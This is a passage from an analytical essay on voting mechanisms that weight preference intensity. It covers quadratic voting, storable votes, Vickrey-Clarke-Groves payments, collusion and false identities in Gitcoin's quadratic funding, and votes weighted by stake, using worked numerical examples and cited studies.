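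Economists answer that if a result maximises total willingness to pay, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But this helps the losers only if somebody actually pays them, and quadratic voting wouldn't make that happen. In a vote on whether to pay the losers a given sum, they would put the same value on getting the money as the winners would on keeping it, so the vote would end in deadlock.

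Weyl has also argued that a good tax system removes most of the problem. A dollar may do a rich person less good directly, but the chance of keeping it encourages people to earn more and pay more tax, which eventually benefits the poor. With the best possible taxes, a dollar would do equal good in anyone's hands. Probably no country is close to this point, and a voting system has to work in bad times too.

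Another way to deal with differences in wealth is to vary the price. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's wealth, one vote could cost 1% of that wealth, two votes 4%, and so on. Under the model's assumptions, this makes votes proportional to utility again. But someone would have to decide how much a dollar matters to each person. A superintelligence might predict very well how people's lives change with their income, but deciding how much those changes should count is partly a moral judgement. It also requires the interpersonal comparison that using a market price seemed to avoid.

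The other main objection to selling votes is that it can be unfair even when the result is good. People who must live under a decision have an equal claim to a say in it, just as two people who own equal shares of a house have equal rights over it even if one loves it much more. This equal claim is compatible with weighting votes by intensity. If everyone had the same wealth, a person who bought few votes would have no complaint, because they could have bought more at the same sacrifice as anyone else. When wealth is unequal, the poor have less opportunity to influence the result, and the system in effect excludes anyone who can't afford to vote at all.

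Eric Posner and Weyl, who proposed quadratic voting for politics in *Voting Squared* (2015), argue that it should make politics more equal. Rich people already buy influence through donations and lobbying, and Posner and Weyl think buying votes could replace some of this and reduce money's influence overall. They could be right, but nobody has tested this prediction in a national election. Even if they are right, making money part of the voting rules is different from failing to keep it out of politics.

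They also argue that redistribution is partly insurance. Since people don't know how rich they will be later, many would pay for a policy that protects the poor. This works well only if people face similar risks, and in that case majority rule would probably choose much the same policy. A person born into poverty has already suffered the misfortune that such insurance would cover.

### Paying with voice credits

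Equal budgets of voice credits remove the advantage of wealth. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, present this version as a reform for democracies. A voter has B credits to spend on several questions, and casting v votes on a question still costs v² credits. If the voter thinks p is the same for every question, the best plan is to make votes on each question proportional to how much it matters. Spending the whole budget then gives

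vₖ = √B · uₖ / √(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_K²),

where uₖ is the person's utility from getting their way on question k, and K is the number of questions. The square root at the bottom is the length of the person's list of preferences, in the geometric sense in which a triangle's long side is the square root of the sum of the other two sides squared.

Dividing by this length gives everyone's preferences the same total size, so caring ten times as much about everything doesn't change a person's votes. With only one question, everyone casts √B votes, and the system becomes majority rule. If each voter has 100 credits and the permanent change is the only question, it passes by 600 votes to 400.

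Quadratic voting and storable votes give different results on the ballot about the change and the road. The sixty care equally about both, so each of them spends 50 credits on each issue and gets 7.07 votes on it. The forty care three times as much about the change, so each of them spends 90 credits against it and 10 against the road. The 90 credits give each of them 9.49 votes against the change. The change passes by 424 to 379, and the group is 40 units worse off, as under majority rule. With storable votes, the forty defeated the change by 80 to 60. With quadratic voting, they would lose even if they spent all their credits against it, because 40 people can cast at most 400 votes.

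Adding a second road that matters to everybody as much as the first reverses the result. The sixty now divide their credits three ways, and the forty defeat the change by 362 to 346. Both roads pass, and the group ends up 40 units better off. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore decide whether the change passes by adding an unrelated question.

Suppose a minority puts all its credits on one of K questions while the majority spreads its credits evenly. Under quadratic voting, the minority can win that question only if the majority is less than √K times as large. Under storable votes, the limit is K times. With ten questions, 10 people could beat 90 on one of them under storable votes, but they would lose by 285 to 100 under quadratic voting. The quadratic price makes it harder for very small groups to decide a question, but it also means a larger minority needs a longer ballot before it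 can win anything.

All of this depends on voters treating p as the same for every question. In the ballot with two roads, the sixty can see that the roads will pass easily. If each of them moves 7 credits from the roads to the change, they win all three questions. If everybody expects only the change to be close, they will all spend nearly all their credits on it, and the larger side will win. Casella and Sanchez, who set out the derivation with p constant, say the assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, but suggest that the departures may be too subtle for voters to notice. That is plausible for a long ballot in a large electorate, but not for a ballot with one obviously important question.

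### The California test

Casella and Sanchez also used their 2016 survey of Californians to compare storable votes with quadratic voting. After they removed incomplete and careless replies, 306 people had used storable votes, with one regular vote on each of four propositions and a single bonus vote, and 313 had used a simplified quadratic ballot. The second group could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, with no more than one vote on each proposition. These weights were close to the 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2 that exact quadratic voting would have given. To encourage people to vote seriously, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

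Neither system changed any result in the original samples, though the quadratic vote on immigration was close, at 124.6 to 124.4. The simulated electorates were more informative. Casella and Sanchez scored each system under four assumptions about how people use their votes, again on a scale from 0% for a coin toss to 100% for full efficiency.

| | Majority voting | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
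|---|---|---|---|
| Storable votes sample | 71% | 85% | not tested |
| Quadratic voting sample | 94% | not tested | 98% |
| Both samples combined | 89% | 94% | 97% |

In the combined sample, the minority won at least one proposition in 34% of simulations with quadratic voting and 18% with storable votes. Total welfare fell in 13% of those cases with quadratic voting and 14% with storable votes. Many of the extra minority victories under quadratic voting brought only small gains.

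Both systems did better than majority voting, but the differences in the table are not statistically significant. People in the survey also concentrated their votes too much. About 40% chose the single heavy vote, when the theory recommended it for only 24%. Adding regular votes that everyone had to cast improved the results, which suggests that a practical quadratic ballot might need a safeguard against over-concentration.

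Another limitation of the scale is that it gives everyone's preferences the same total, while the quadratic formula gives them the same length (the square root of the sum of their squares). Someone who puts all 100 points on one proposition has a length twice that of someone who puts 25 on each of the four. The survey can't show which way of putting people on a common scale is right.

### Measuring intensity in surveys

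Researchers have also used quadratic voting to measure how much people care about issues, without deciding anything. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) gave a representative sample of 3,551 Americans one of three questionnaires about ten issues, including gun control, abortion and the minimum wage. One group rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy. A second group also rated how important each issue was to them personally. The third group had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the ten policies.

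The researchers then checked whether the answers predicted what people did. Respondents could promise part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them answered again and could write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

Quadratic votes predicted donations significantly better than simple ratings did. On the later tasks, their predictive effect was at least twice that of simple ratings, though these estimates were less precise because there were fewer respondents. Adding the importance question to the simple ratings raised their effect by at most half. The advantage of quadratic voting came mainly from distinguishing between people who had all given the most extreme rating. When they had to spend credits on votes, those who cared less cast fewer votes, and they tended to behave accordingly.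 For example, women and men gave similar ratings to a law requiring equal pay, but the people who spent the most credits on it were more likely to be women.

The method was harder to use. About 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1% for the others, although an earlier study, *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017), found no such difference. Cavaillé and colleagues also warn that two people who each spend nine credits on a policy may not care about it equally. Their behavioural test can't show whether they do, because donating or writing a letter also depends on how much money or time a person can spare.

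### Colorado and other trials

The best-known political use of quadratic voting has been in Colorado. In spring 2019, the state legislature had $40 million for more than 100 bills that would together cost over $120 million (The Colorado Sun, 2019). The year before, Democratic representatives had each voted for the 15 bills they most wanted to fund. According to RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, this produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar support. In 2019 the Democrats switched to quadratic voting, with 100 credits each, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block 'quadratic voting' by legislative Democrats* (2023).

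The new polls gave a clear order of priorities, and the state senate and several government agencies began using them too. But RadicalxChange helped to design and run the polls, so it is not a neutral judge of them. A clearer ranking is not necessarily better, and other ballots that let people give some bills more votes than others might also have produced one. Party leaders treated the results as advice and sometimes funded low-ranked bills they considered essential.

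The polls' anonymity led to a lawsuit. In its *Order Re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024), Denver District Court found quadratic voting lawful and useful for setting priorities in limited time, but ruled that legislators had broken Colorado's open meetings law by voting separately through an outside company and keeping the individual votes from the public. Lawmakers had argued that the polls didn't decide the fate of any bill, according to KUNC's *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system* (2024). That spring they adopted a different process, as Marianne Goodland reported in *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend money on*.

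The blockchain network Optimism also used quadratic voting in its first funding round. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) reports that voters spread tokens over projects and that each project's share of the money depended on the sum of the square roots of the tokens it received. Later rounds used averages and then medians instead.

Some AI systems now use the square-root rule among themselves. In *Mixture-of-Models* (2026), several language models propose answers to a problem and then score each other's proposals with a budget of 100 points each. A model can add 1 to one proposal's score by giving it all 100 points, or add 0.5 to each of four proposals by giving them 25 points each. The models are judging which answer is correct, so we can learn little from this system about how to treat people who want different things.

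Quadratic voting may be a poor way to pool knowledge. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, describes a result by Benhaim and colleagues for groups whose members all want the same outcome but know different amounts about how to get it. The rising price can lead better-informed members to abstain, and the group may then do worse than if each vote had cost the same. Many public questions involve both knowledge and preferences. Some of the forty may oppose the permanent change because it would hurt them, and others because they know about a danger the sixty have overlooked.

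## Misreporting, collusion and false identities

Storable votes and quadratic voting both make people give something up for each extra vote, because people would otherwise have an incentive to exaggerate how much they care. Suppose a superintelligence asks the 100 people in the running example how much they care about the permanent change, on a scale from 0 to 10, and adds up the answers on each side. If the 60 supporters honestly answer 1 and the 40 opponents honestly answer 3, the change loses by 120 to 60. But a higher number can only help a person's own side, so everyone answers 10 and the change passes by 600 to 400, as it would under majority rule.

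Averaging people's reports has a similar weakness. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines a proposal to average people's moral preferences to decide what self-driving cars should do in unavoidable accidents. Each person's preferences are represented by an arrow whose direction shows how they weigh the features of an accident, and the car follows the average arrow. The model divides the population into a majority and a minority, each with uniform preferences. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can misreport its own preferences, tilting its arrow the opposite way until the average points where the majority wants. So if the groups settle on reports that neither would want to change, the majority wins every disputed case. Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population.

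Picking a person at random and doing what that person wants is one rule that gives nobody a reason to lie. But it would pass the permanent change six times in ten, however much the forty stood to lose.

### Charging people for the loss they cause

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without ignoring intensity. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which takes its name from three economists, people report how many dollars it is worth to them to get their way, and the option with the larger total wins. People whose reports are pivotal, meaning that they change the result, pay the net loss they impose on everyone else:

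payment = L − W,

where L is the total that other people reported for the losing option and W is the total that other people reported for the winning one. Nobody else pays anything.

Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, give an example with three voters. Option A is worth $30 to one voter and $40 to another, and option B is worth $60 to the third. A wins by $70 to $60. Without the $30 voter, B would have won by $60 to $40, so that voter pays the $20 difference. Likewise, the $40 voter pays $30. B's supporter didn't change the result and pays nothing.

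None of them could have gained by lying. If the $30 voter had reported $25, A would still have won and the payment would still have been $20, because it depends only on what other people reported. If the voter had reported $15, B would have won, and the voter would have lost something worth $30 to save $20. If B's supporter had reported $100, B would have won, but the supporter would have paid $70 for something worth $60. A person's report affects whether they get their way but not the price they pay, so reporting the true value is best whatever other people do. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, says that with any number of options, each person pays the difference between the most value the others could have had without them and the value the others actually get.

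In the running example, if a unit of utility is worth a dollar to everyone and everyone reports honestly, the change loses by $120 to $60. Removing one opponent would still leave $117 against it, so nobody is pivotal and nobody pays.

When somebody does pay, it is less clear what to do with the money. If voters get it back, they have a reason to distort their reports to increase their share. Tideman and Tullock say the organisers must waste the money or give it to non-voters, though they think splitting it equally among more than about 100 voters would do little harm. The organisers can't compensate the losers either, because people who expected compensation would exaggerate their losses. A householder would have their house demolished for a new park, and get nothing, if the neighbours reported a gain larger than the householder's loss. Tideman and Tullock relied on constitutional limits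 to rule out such proposals. Reporting preferences in dollars also favours the rich, as buying quadratic votes with money does.

In *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, Tideman (1983) found that groups of 10 to 60 people could use the method without much difficulty, though it took time. The result differed from majority rule in about a tenth of cases. Many participants liked that it took intensity of preference into account, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote.

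### How two people can avoid paying

Tideman and Tullock admitted that coalitions could exploit their method, and a coalition of two is enough. If two of the sixty each report $100, the total for the change is 58 + 200 = $258, against $120. If either one's report were removed, the change would still pass by $158 to $120. Neither is pivotal, so neither pays, and the group ends up $60 worse off.

The forty could respond with two reports of $1,000, and the sixty could then report even more. A cap on reports would end this race but wouldn't make people report honestly. With a cap of $10, eight colluding supporters could pass the change without paying. If everyone reports $10, the change passes by $600 to $400, nobody is pivotal, and nobody can do better by changing only their own report. The outcome is then the same as under majority rule, even if nobody has made a deal. A cap of $3 would raise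 the number of colluders needed to 32, but whoever set it would have to know that nobody had more than $3 at stake.

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, calls this perhaps the mechanism's most severe defect. He adds that people would have to set aside cash for the full amount they report, because otherwise they could exaggerate and plead bankruptcy in the rare case that they had to pay.

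### Spreading votes under quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, people can avoid the rising price of extra votes by spreading the votes among themselves. One person pays 100 for ten votes, but ten people who cast one vote each pay only 10 in total.

When votes cost money, a colluding group also has a reason to buy more of them. People acting alone consider only their own gain from each vote, while a group of M people considers the gains of all its members. As Weyl shows, the group therefore buys M times as many votes as its members would separately. In the running example, the change fails by 12 votes to 6 if each vote has a 0.2 chance of deciding the result. If nine of the sixty supporters collude and that chance stays the same, each of the nine buys 0.9 votes instead of 0.1 and pays 81 cents instead of 1 cent. The votes for the change then rise from 6 to 13.2, and it passes.

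The forty can collude too, and because they care more, nine colluders on their side would raise its total to 33.6. If everyone on each side colludes, each side's votes are proportional to its size multiplied by its total stake. The change then fails by 4,800 to 3,600. But if each of the forty would lose 2 units instead of 3, the change would wrongly pass by 3,600 to 3,200, because multiplying by size favours the larger side.

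In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson worries that a bloc's advantage under quadratic voting keeps growing with its size. A commenter replies that the incentive to collude should be even stronger under one person, one vote, where nobody can buy a second vote. That is a fair point about people who want to control the votes of others who disagree or don't care. But on a single question, sixty people who already agree have sixty votes under majority rule whether or not they organise, while under quadratic voting they can get more votes by organising.

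Equal budgets of voice credits limit what a bloc can spend, but its members can still trade support. The forum post *quadratic voting and collusion* describes two friends with 100 units each, who care about different causes. If they act alone, each casts 10 votes for their own cause. If both split their budgets equally between the two causes, each cause gets 14.1 votes. Ten friends with ten causes could get 31.6 votes for each cause by splitting their budgets in the same way.

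The usual defence is a secret ballot so strict that voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to, which also hinders ordinary vote trading. It works well against strangers who want to buy votes, but less well against collusion between friends. The post points out that people often keep promises that nobody can check, and that two people who can predict each other accurately may be able to cooperate without checking.

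Votes would also be cheap to buy, because one vote rarely decides a large election and a seller gives up almost nothing. Someone who bought enough votes would control the whole decision. Identity checks don't solve this. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that vote buying and coercion can defeat any online system in which voters create their own cryptographic keys in an unsecured environment.

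### How many conspirators it takes

Weyl estimated how large a conspiracy would have to be to distort a quadratic vote on the scale of California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. The estimates rest on approximations, not full proofs. The worst case is a group of the people with the most extreme preferences, all on the side with less at stake overall. If nobody suspects them and they all keep their agreement, three to seven people could be enough, barely more than the two who can defeat Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. If members break the agreement whenever doing so benefits them, the group needs nearly 100 people.

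Public suspicion makes collusion much harder, because people who think a plot is likely buy more votes to guard against it. Weyl calculates that 100 colluders would then raise expected inefficiency, on Lalley and Weyl's scale, from 0.058% to about 0.5%. Significant damage would take roughly a thousand colluders. One person using false identities would need one or two dozen of them if nobody expected fraud, and hundreds of thousands if people did.

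Weyl concludes that the authorities would probably notice any scheme large enough to matter. This is convincing for a scheme with hundreds of thousands of false identities, but not for one among seven friends who keep quiet. The public's reaction also depends on people being able to spend more on votes. With voice credits, they could guard against a plot only by giving up votes on other questions, and if there is only one question, they have already spent all their credits on it.

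### False identities at Gitcoin

Quadratic funding, a related method of dividing money between projects, provides a practical record of cheating with false identities. People donate to the projects they like, and a sponsor's fund adds a subsidy. As Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) explain in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, the formula sets a project's total funding at

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual donations. A single donation of $100 attracts no subsidy. If the same person gives $1 from each of 100 accounts, the formula sets the total at $10,000, which includes a subsidy of $9,900. In practice, organisers scale the subsidies to fit a fixed fund, so the cheat takes money from other projects.

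The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has used quadratic funding since 2018, mostly for open-source software and other public goods. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* estimates how many accounts were false in four successive rounds.

| Funding round | Estimated share of accounts that were false | Share of accounts that Gitcoin flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| 12 | 16.4% | 27.9% |
| 13 | 14.1% | about 12% |
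| 14 | 22.1% | 35.8% |

In round 14, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors but estimated that only about 9,900 were false, which implies that it flagged at least about 6,000 honest accounts. It partly blamed a cut in human evaluations from 12,000 to 3,000. Gitcoin also estimated that its countermeasures had prevented $879,000 of losses to fraud. Many of the cheats donated from several accounts because they hoped that projects would later give free tokens to donors, not because they wanted to divert subsidies.

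Gitcoin had been more lenient in round 9. It had too many suspicious accounts for people to review individually, so Gitcoin covered the cost of the suspected fraud and made sure no project received less than it expected.

Strict identity checks shut out honest people too. In an example from Gitcoin's brief, 20 of 100 accounts are false. If the organisers demand proof of identity, perhaps only 20 people complete the checks and another 20 get partway. If the organisers let everyone in and then remove the accounts that look false, they might remove 15, including two honest ones, and miss seven false ones. Gitcoin argued that the second approach does more to empower the many over the wealthy.

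Gitcoin later adopted a different formula, designed by Miller and colleagues, that gives less subsidy to projects whose donors resemble one another. The formula puts donors into overlapping groups according to the projects they support. For each pair of groups, it adds to a project's subsidy only if the project has donors from each group who don't belong to the other. A hundred accounts that all support the same project and nothing else therefore add very little to its subsidy. Organisers used this formula, or a blend of it with the old one, in 32 of the 38 rounds after its introduction. All eight round managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed thought it distributed money better. Gitcoin's *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* describes the formula's effect on false identities as large but incomplete.

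The formula can't distinguish false accounts from honest people who happen to agree. One manager complained that donors lost influence when they independently reached the same opinion of a project. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) includes a complaint from a software team called Recon, which came fifth in total donations and 13th in number of donors but 28th in subsidy. Only nine of its donations, worth about $150, qualified for a subsidy. The formula heavily discounted four of those because they came from people who had supported no other project.

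A similar rule would treat the forty in the running example badly because, under its formula, their votes would look much like those of one person with forty accounts. They might vote only on the permanent change, since it threatens them more than anything else does, and they would all vote the same way for the same reason.

### What a superintelligence could prevent

A superintelligence could probably do more about false identities than about misreporting or collusion. It could check that each voter is a real person who hasn't already voted, and help honest people through the checks. It would still need some record of everyone on Earth, including people with good reasons to hide from their governments. Identity checks also wouldn't stop anyone from creating new voters who are real.

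A superintelligence might also detect exaggeration. If it knew how strongly each person felt, it could ignore false reports, and nobody would need to pay to prove their honesty. But it would have to infer those feelings from evidence such as behaviour, which *Aggregation* warns can reflect habit, tiredness or strategy instead of underlying preferences. People who knew that their conduct affected their voting weight could fake distress, though anyone who really came to care more would not be lying.

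Side deals would be harder to stop. A superintelligence could trace payments and written contracts, but it would have to monitor private conversations to find promises between friends. If two supporters each guess that the other will report $100, there is no agreement to find. *Aggregation* sets out Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the context in which people shared it. By that standard, using a remark to a friend as evidence of vote trading would violate privacy, even if the superintelligence interpreted the remark correctly. The superintelligence might also need to see people's ballots to catch those who trade votes. Voters might then reasonably fear the superintelligence or whoever had access to its records.

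Even perfect detection wouldn't settle which agreements to forbid. A commenter on *quadratic voting and collusion* gives the example of the Teamsters, an American trade union that allied with the civil rights movement in the 1960s. Groups that openly support each other's causes gain votes in the same way as two friends who split their budgets. Another commenter objects that the quadratic price is supposed to measure how much people care, and that spreading votes across people defeats this purpose even when done honestly. A third would call it collusion only if it were secret, illegal or deceptive. Choosing between these views depends on whether a vote should measure only individual feelings or also reward cooperation.

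Votes can also be misleading when nobody votes strategically. Miller and colleagues prove that quadratic funding overfunds projects when people care about one another, because one person's benefit also increases other people's donations. Honest reports of intensity have the same problem. Suppose each of the sixty values every other supporter's gain at 2% of their own. Each honestly values the change at 1 + 59 × 0.02 = 2.18 units. Their total rises to about 131, which beats the forty's 120 if the forty don't care about one another similarly.

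A superintelligence could subtract this sympathy and count only what each person stands to gain or lose personally. Miller and colleagues do this when they measure social welfare, to avoid counting the same benefit twice. But in a vote, this would disregard some of the things people care about most, such as what happens to their children.

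## A say in proportion to stake

Another way to protect the forty is to weight votes by what people stand to gain or lose, rather than by how strongly they feel. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, the philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They count everything that makes a life go well among a person's interests, not only money. They accept one person, one vote where stakes are roughly equal, which they think is the case in most important elections. Where stakes are unequal, they would give more voting power to people with more at stake and no vote to people with no stake.

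The principle explains some familiar limits on majority rule. It gives a vote on a town's bus routes only to people with a stake in them, whereas equal power for everyone over everything would give the whole world a vote. It also gives each person full power over their own thoughts, since no one else has a stake in them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore treat individual rights and majority voting as applications of the same idea, while other theorists see a conflict between them. They also believe the principle calls for some kind of world government, because so many problems are now worldwide.

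Many political theorists accept some version of the all-affected principle, under which a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. In *Democracy and the Common Good*, Berndt Rasmussen (2013) gives an example in which the majority depends on whose votes are counted. In 2006, about 53% of voters in the City of Stockholm supported a permanent congestion tax. Fourteen of the surrounding municipalities held their own referendums, because their residents drove into the city too, and about 60% of those voters opposed it. When all the votes are combined, 52.5% were against the tax, but it still went ahead.

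The all-affected principle determines who votes, but not how much each vote counts. If all votes count equally, someone whom a decision hardly affects has as much say as someone whose life it could ruin, while someone it doesn't affect at all has none. The political theorist Eva Erman points out this odd result in a passage that Angell (2024) quotes with approval in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*

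### Respect, autonomy and good results

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three arguments for their principle. The first starts from equal respect, the usual justification for equal votes. They think that justification depends on an unstated assumption that stakes are equal. When stakes are as unequal as those of the sixty and the forty, equal votes show the forty little respect.

Angell and Huseby's (2020) second argument, in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, is that people have more control over their own lives if they have the most power over the decisions that affect them most. They illustrate this with three people and three proposals. Each person badly wants one proposal to pass and slightly prefers that the other two fail. The table shows one possible set of stakes.

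| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (10) | No (1) | No (1) |
| B | No (1) | Yes (10) | No (1) |
| C | No (1) | No (1) | Yes (10) |

With equal votes, every proposal fails by two to one. If votes are proportional to stakes, every proposal passes by 10 to 2, and each person ends up 8 units better off than if all three had failed. Berndt Rasmussen imagines a pub where equal votes cause the same problem. The pub polls its customers about what to show on television, whether to charge for entry and whether to allow smoking. Each third of the customers loses the only vote it really cares about, so nobody comes.

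Everyone gains in these examples because each person has the most at stake on some questions. On a single question, giving some people more control leaves others with less. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's claim that proportional power is bound to increase autonomy is therefore too strong for a vote on the permanent change alone. The argument for proportional power in that vote has to be that losing control would be worse for the forty than for the sixty, which is plausible but requires comparing the two groups' losses.

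The third argument is that weighting votes by stake leads to the best results, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey support it with a theorem.

### Why the weighted winner has the highest total

Let Iᵢ(x) be how well option x serves person i's interests, measured on the same scale for everyone. Let f be a function applied to each person's level before the results are added up. If f leaves the levels unchanged, the aim is to maximize their total. If f is concave, meaning that its graph rises but gets flatter, the same gain adds more to the total when it goes to someone who is worse off. Philosophers call the aim of maximizing this second total prioritarian.

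When people vote between options x and y, each person's voting weight is

wᵢ = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|,

which is the size of the difference the choice makes to them. Suppose everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests better. Then x wins if the combined weight of the people who do better under x is greater than that of the people who do better under y:

Σ (x's voters) [f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))] > Σ (y's voters) [f(Iᵢ(y)) − f(Iᵢ(x))].

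Moving the right-hand side to the left reverses its sign, so every person's term now has the same form. Collecting the terms for x on one side and those for y on the other gives

Σ (everyone) f(Iᵢ(x)) > Σ (everyone) f(Iᵢ(y)).

So x beats y exactly when x has the higher total. In the running example, each of the sixty has a weight of 1 and each of the forty has a weight of 3, so the change fails by 120 to 60. Unlike storable votes or voice credits, this method works even if the change is the only question anyone ever votes on.

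The theorem also rules out cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. Suppose three residents are choosing what to build on an empty plot.

| | Park | School | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Cleo | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 7 |

With equal votes, the park beats the school, the school beats the clinic and the clinic beats the park, each by two to one. With votes weighted by stake, the school beats the park by 5 to 3 and the clinic by 10 to 3, and the park beats the clinic by 10 to 5. This is the order of the totals, which can't form a cycle because they are numbers.

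The weights must be set separately for each pair of options because a resident's stake can change from pair to pair. Ada's weight is 1 for the park against the school, 9 for the school against the clinic, and 10 for the park against the clinic. If each resident kept the average of their three weights, Ada would have 6.7, Ben 3.3 and Cleo 2. Ada could then outvote the other two together on every pair, and the park would win even though the school has a higher total. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that working pair by pair could be tedious, since ten options make 45 pairs.

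The proof assumes that people vote for what is best for them, but Berndt Rasmussen shows that its conclusion can hold even when this assumption is not fully met. If some people vote for what is best for the group, they only add weight to the option that would have won anyway. In a large electorate, it can also be enough for voters to be somewhat better than chance at identifying the right option, provided that further conditions hold.

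Tactical voting is a bigger threat with more than two options. If Ada pretends to prefer the clinic to the school, the clinic beats the school by 12 to 1 and the cycle returns. Whether this gets Ada the park depends on how the group breaks the deadlock. Berndt Rasmussen finds that a lone tactical voter can't do better than produce a cycle, but that is enough to stop the rule from picking the best option.

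Brighouse and Fleurbaey state their principle in terms of power, but the theorem is about voting weight, and the two need not be proportional. They say the principle is a guideline rather than an exact formula, and that weight is a reasonable measure of power in a large electorate. That assumption seems fair for a vote of all humanity.

### Strong feelings and unnoticed harms

Suppose a man on another continent will never see the place that the 100 people share, but campaigns constantly against changing it. If votes cost money, he might buy more of them than all the residents together. Weighting by stake would give him almost no voting power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say explicitly that feeling strongly about an issue does not entitle a person to extra power.

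He may have a stake, though, because he could be miserable for years if the change goes ahead, and misery is bad for anyone's life. Angell describes friends choosing a film and thinks Annie should have more say than the others, because she has a stronger preference against watching a romantic comedy and tends to have nightmares for days after seeing one. Angell and Huseby also allow feelings to count towards a stake. In their view, a stake depends on how many of a person's interests a decision affects, how much it affects them, and how important those interests are to that person.

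Annie's nightmares come from sitting through the film, while the campaigner's misery comes from disapproving of what other people do. Counting his misery would give extra weight to whoever minds most about how other people live. It would also undermine the argument for individual rights, because my neighbours would gain a stake in my beliefs by being upset about them. But leaving out all such distress would be harsh on, for example, a religious community that stood to lose a holy place its members had never visited.

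Conversely, a person may have a great deal at stake and not know it. Suppose the change would ruin the health of some of the forty, who are unaware of the danger. Under quadratic voting they would buy few votes or none. Weighting by stake gives each of them three votes, but they still have to use them. If 21 of the forty don't vote, the change passes by 60 to 57. If 11 of them vote for it by mistake, it passes by 93 to 87, because each mistaken voter adds three votes to the wrong side. Brighouse and Fleurbaey rely on public debate to correct such errors, and a superintelligence could probably help by telling people how each option would affect them.

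Some people might understand what they stand to lose and still not care. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention women who support decisions that keep them subordinate, and call such cases particularly difficult. Overruling these women would be disrespectful, but giving them heavier votes would speed up the harm.

Young children and people not yet born can't vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want trustees to use these people's share of the power, and suggest that the whole electorate act as trustee for children on major political questions. This could work badly if it meant dividing the children's votes equally among the adults. If 20 children would each lose 3 units from the change, they would have 60 votes between them, and 36 of those would go to the change's supporters.

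### Three ways of setting the weights

Angell and Huseby want each person's weight on a decision to depend only on how much that decision affects them. Someone who has a lot at stake in many decisions would have more influence in total than someone who rarely does. Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) argue in *Double Voting* that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. As Angell and Huseby describe Goodin and Tanasoca's scheme, each person would divide one vote among all the decisions that affect them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow extra weight for people who are badly off.

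All these methods pass X, Y and Z in the table of three proposals, so the table shows what is wrong with equal votes but not which alternative is best. To see how the methods differ, suppose everything matters a tenth as much to C as before, so that C has a stake of 1 in Z and 0.1 in each of X and Y.

| Rule | Proposals X and Y | Proposal Z |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | Fail, 2 to 1 | Fails, 2 to 1 |
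| Weight set separately for each decision | Pass, 10 to 1.1 | Fails, 2 to 1 |
| Equal total for each person | Pass, 0.83 to 0.17 | Passes, 0.83 to 0.17 |
| Triple weight for C, who is badly off | Pass, 10 to 1.3 | Passes, 3 to 2 |

Under Z, A and B would lose 2 units and C would gain only 1, so Angell and Huseby's rule gives the highest total. But C then loses the only vote that matters much to C, and could keep losing such votes for life. Giving everyone the same total weight across all votes prevents this, but ignores how much C has at stake compared with other people. Like voice credits, it reduces to majority rule when there is only one question.

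Angell and Huseby's main objection to giving everyone an equal total of voting power concerns people who vote in more than one country. Suppose Albert votes in France and Brita votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and begin to care about Australia's border rules. France has more influence in the world than Sweden, so equalising Albert's and Brita's power would mean giving Albert a vote in Australia that counts for less than Brita's, although Australian laws affect them equally. Angell and Huseby call this resource fetishism, because it equalises votes for their own sake rather than for their effect on people's lives. The objection would largely disappear if everybody voted on the same worldwide questions.

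Giving priority to the badly off can reverse a result. Suppose the sixty start at a level of 1 and would rise to 2, while the forty start at 100 and would fall to 97, and let f be the square root. Each of the sixty then has a weight of about 0.41, and each of the forty has a weight of about 0.15. The change passes by about 24.9 to 6.0, even though it lowers the unweighted total by 60 units.

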